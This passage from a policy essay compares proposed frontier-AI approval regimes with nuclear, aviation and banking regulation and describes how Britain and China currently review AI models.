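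That might be reasonable if hospitals, banks and software companies had improved their defences in the meantime. Somebody would have to check whether they had, and then be free to raise or lower the threshold, which the July FRONTIER Act would not allow.

### Do the older regimes tell us anything about AI?

Critics of the comparison argue that AI systems change far too often for it to hold. Since 2025 the NRC has certified reactor designs for 40 years instead of 15, while a developer may alter a model several times a month. Belfield proposes reviewing the training run instead of every version. A frontier run takes months and uses a large share of a company's computing. When he wrote in 2024, each company did only one or two a year. Companies already plan these runs carefully, so he thinks sharing a risk assessment would add little work.

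This is convincing for security and for the conditions under which a company would stop, but less so for the model's behaviour, because later training and new tools now change so much between runs. Tying approval to a list of assumptions, as suggested for aircraft software, would help only if the regulator learned quickly when an assumption failed.

The lack of an agreed measure of safety is a harder problem. The FAA can set a maximum failure rate for an aircraft's systems, but nobody can calculate such a rate for an AI model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic pitched a bill in October that would let the government block a model if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The bill specifies the size of the disaster, but an official would still have to judge how likely it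 was.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that older regulators also lacked good measures. The Fed rejected Citigroup's plan because the plan's reasoning was weak, even though the bank had passed the numerical test. Boeing had a number for MCAS, and it was badly wrong. So a reviewer can find serious faults in a plan without measuring the total risk. A ban is much harder to justify without that measurement, because the company can't know in advance what would satisfy the official, and outsiders can't tell a sound refusal from a political one. The lack of good measures therefore counts more against licensing than against a duty to submit plans.

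AI can also do harm before release, whereas a reactor without fuel is safe while the NRC decides. Alder's model could break into another company's systems in July, or a thief could copy it during training. This is a reason for earlier review, and pathogen research is a closer precedent than reactors. Its dangers also start in the laboratory, so the new American policy requires review before the government funds an experiment. Belfield mentions risky biological experiments and rocket launches as models for approving training runs. The risk of harm before release does weaken the case for MONITOR, which requires approval only at release.

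Finally, the rule may not reach foreign competitors. A foreign aircraft maker needs American approval to sell to American airlines, but a foreign AI developer can ignore the American market and still post weights that anyone can download. Belfield proposes letting countries import the most advanced chips only if they have certified rules for frontier developers. Inspectors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips to detect secret training runs.

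He acknowledges that his plan depends on training still needing huge concentrations of advanced chips, and the nuclear agreements he draws on took decades to build. The plan would also give excluded countries a strong reason to make their own chips. Still, national review has some value without a treaty. It can protect people from accidents at domestic developers, and good security makes it harder for a foreign competitor to steal a model.

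### Britain tests models without a licensing law

Britain has built up expertise but hasn't given its experts the power to refuse approval. The government opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after committing £100 million to its forerunner, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let its staff test models before release, but the institute can't make a company change or delay a model.

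Safety plans are voluntary too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to promise to publish them. The British government said that year that it would put binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but a year later it had not published a bill. Britain does not let an oil platform operate without an accepted safety case, but it has so far relied on AI developers' cooperation.

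### China approves public services

In China, companies need official clearance before offering many generative AI services to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, this requirement applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of training compute. Companies carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

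The standard mostly covers the content of a model's output. A 2024 technical document lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Companies need at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable when the failures are offensive answers, but it would be far too high if they were instructions for making a pathogen.

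The rules also exempt research and internal use that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese version of Alder could therefore use its model internally for five months without this clearance, just as Alder could under MONITOR. Belfield reported in 2024 that a draft Chinese AI law included a compute threshold and that China's leadership had committed to setting up an AI safety institute. Either could bring China's system closer to those in Europe and America.
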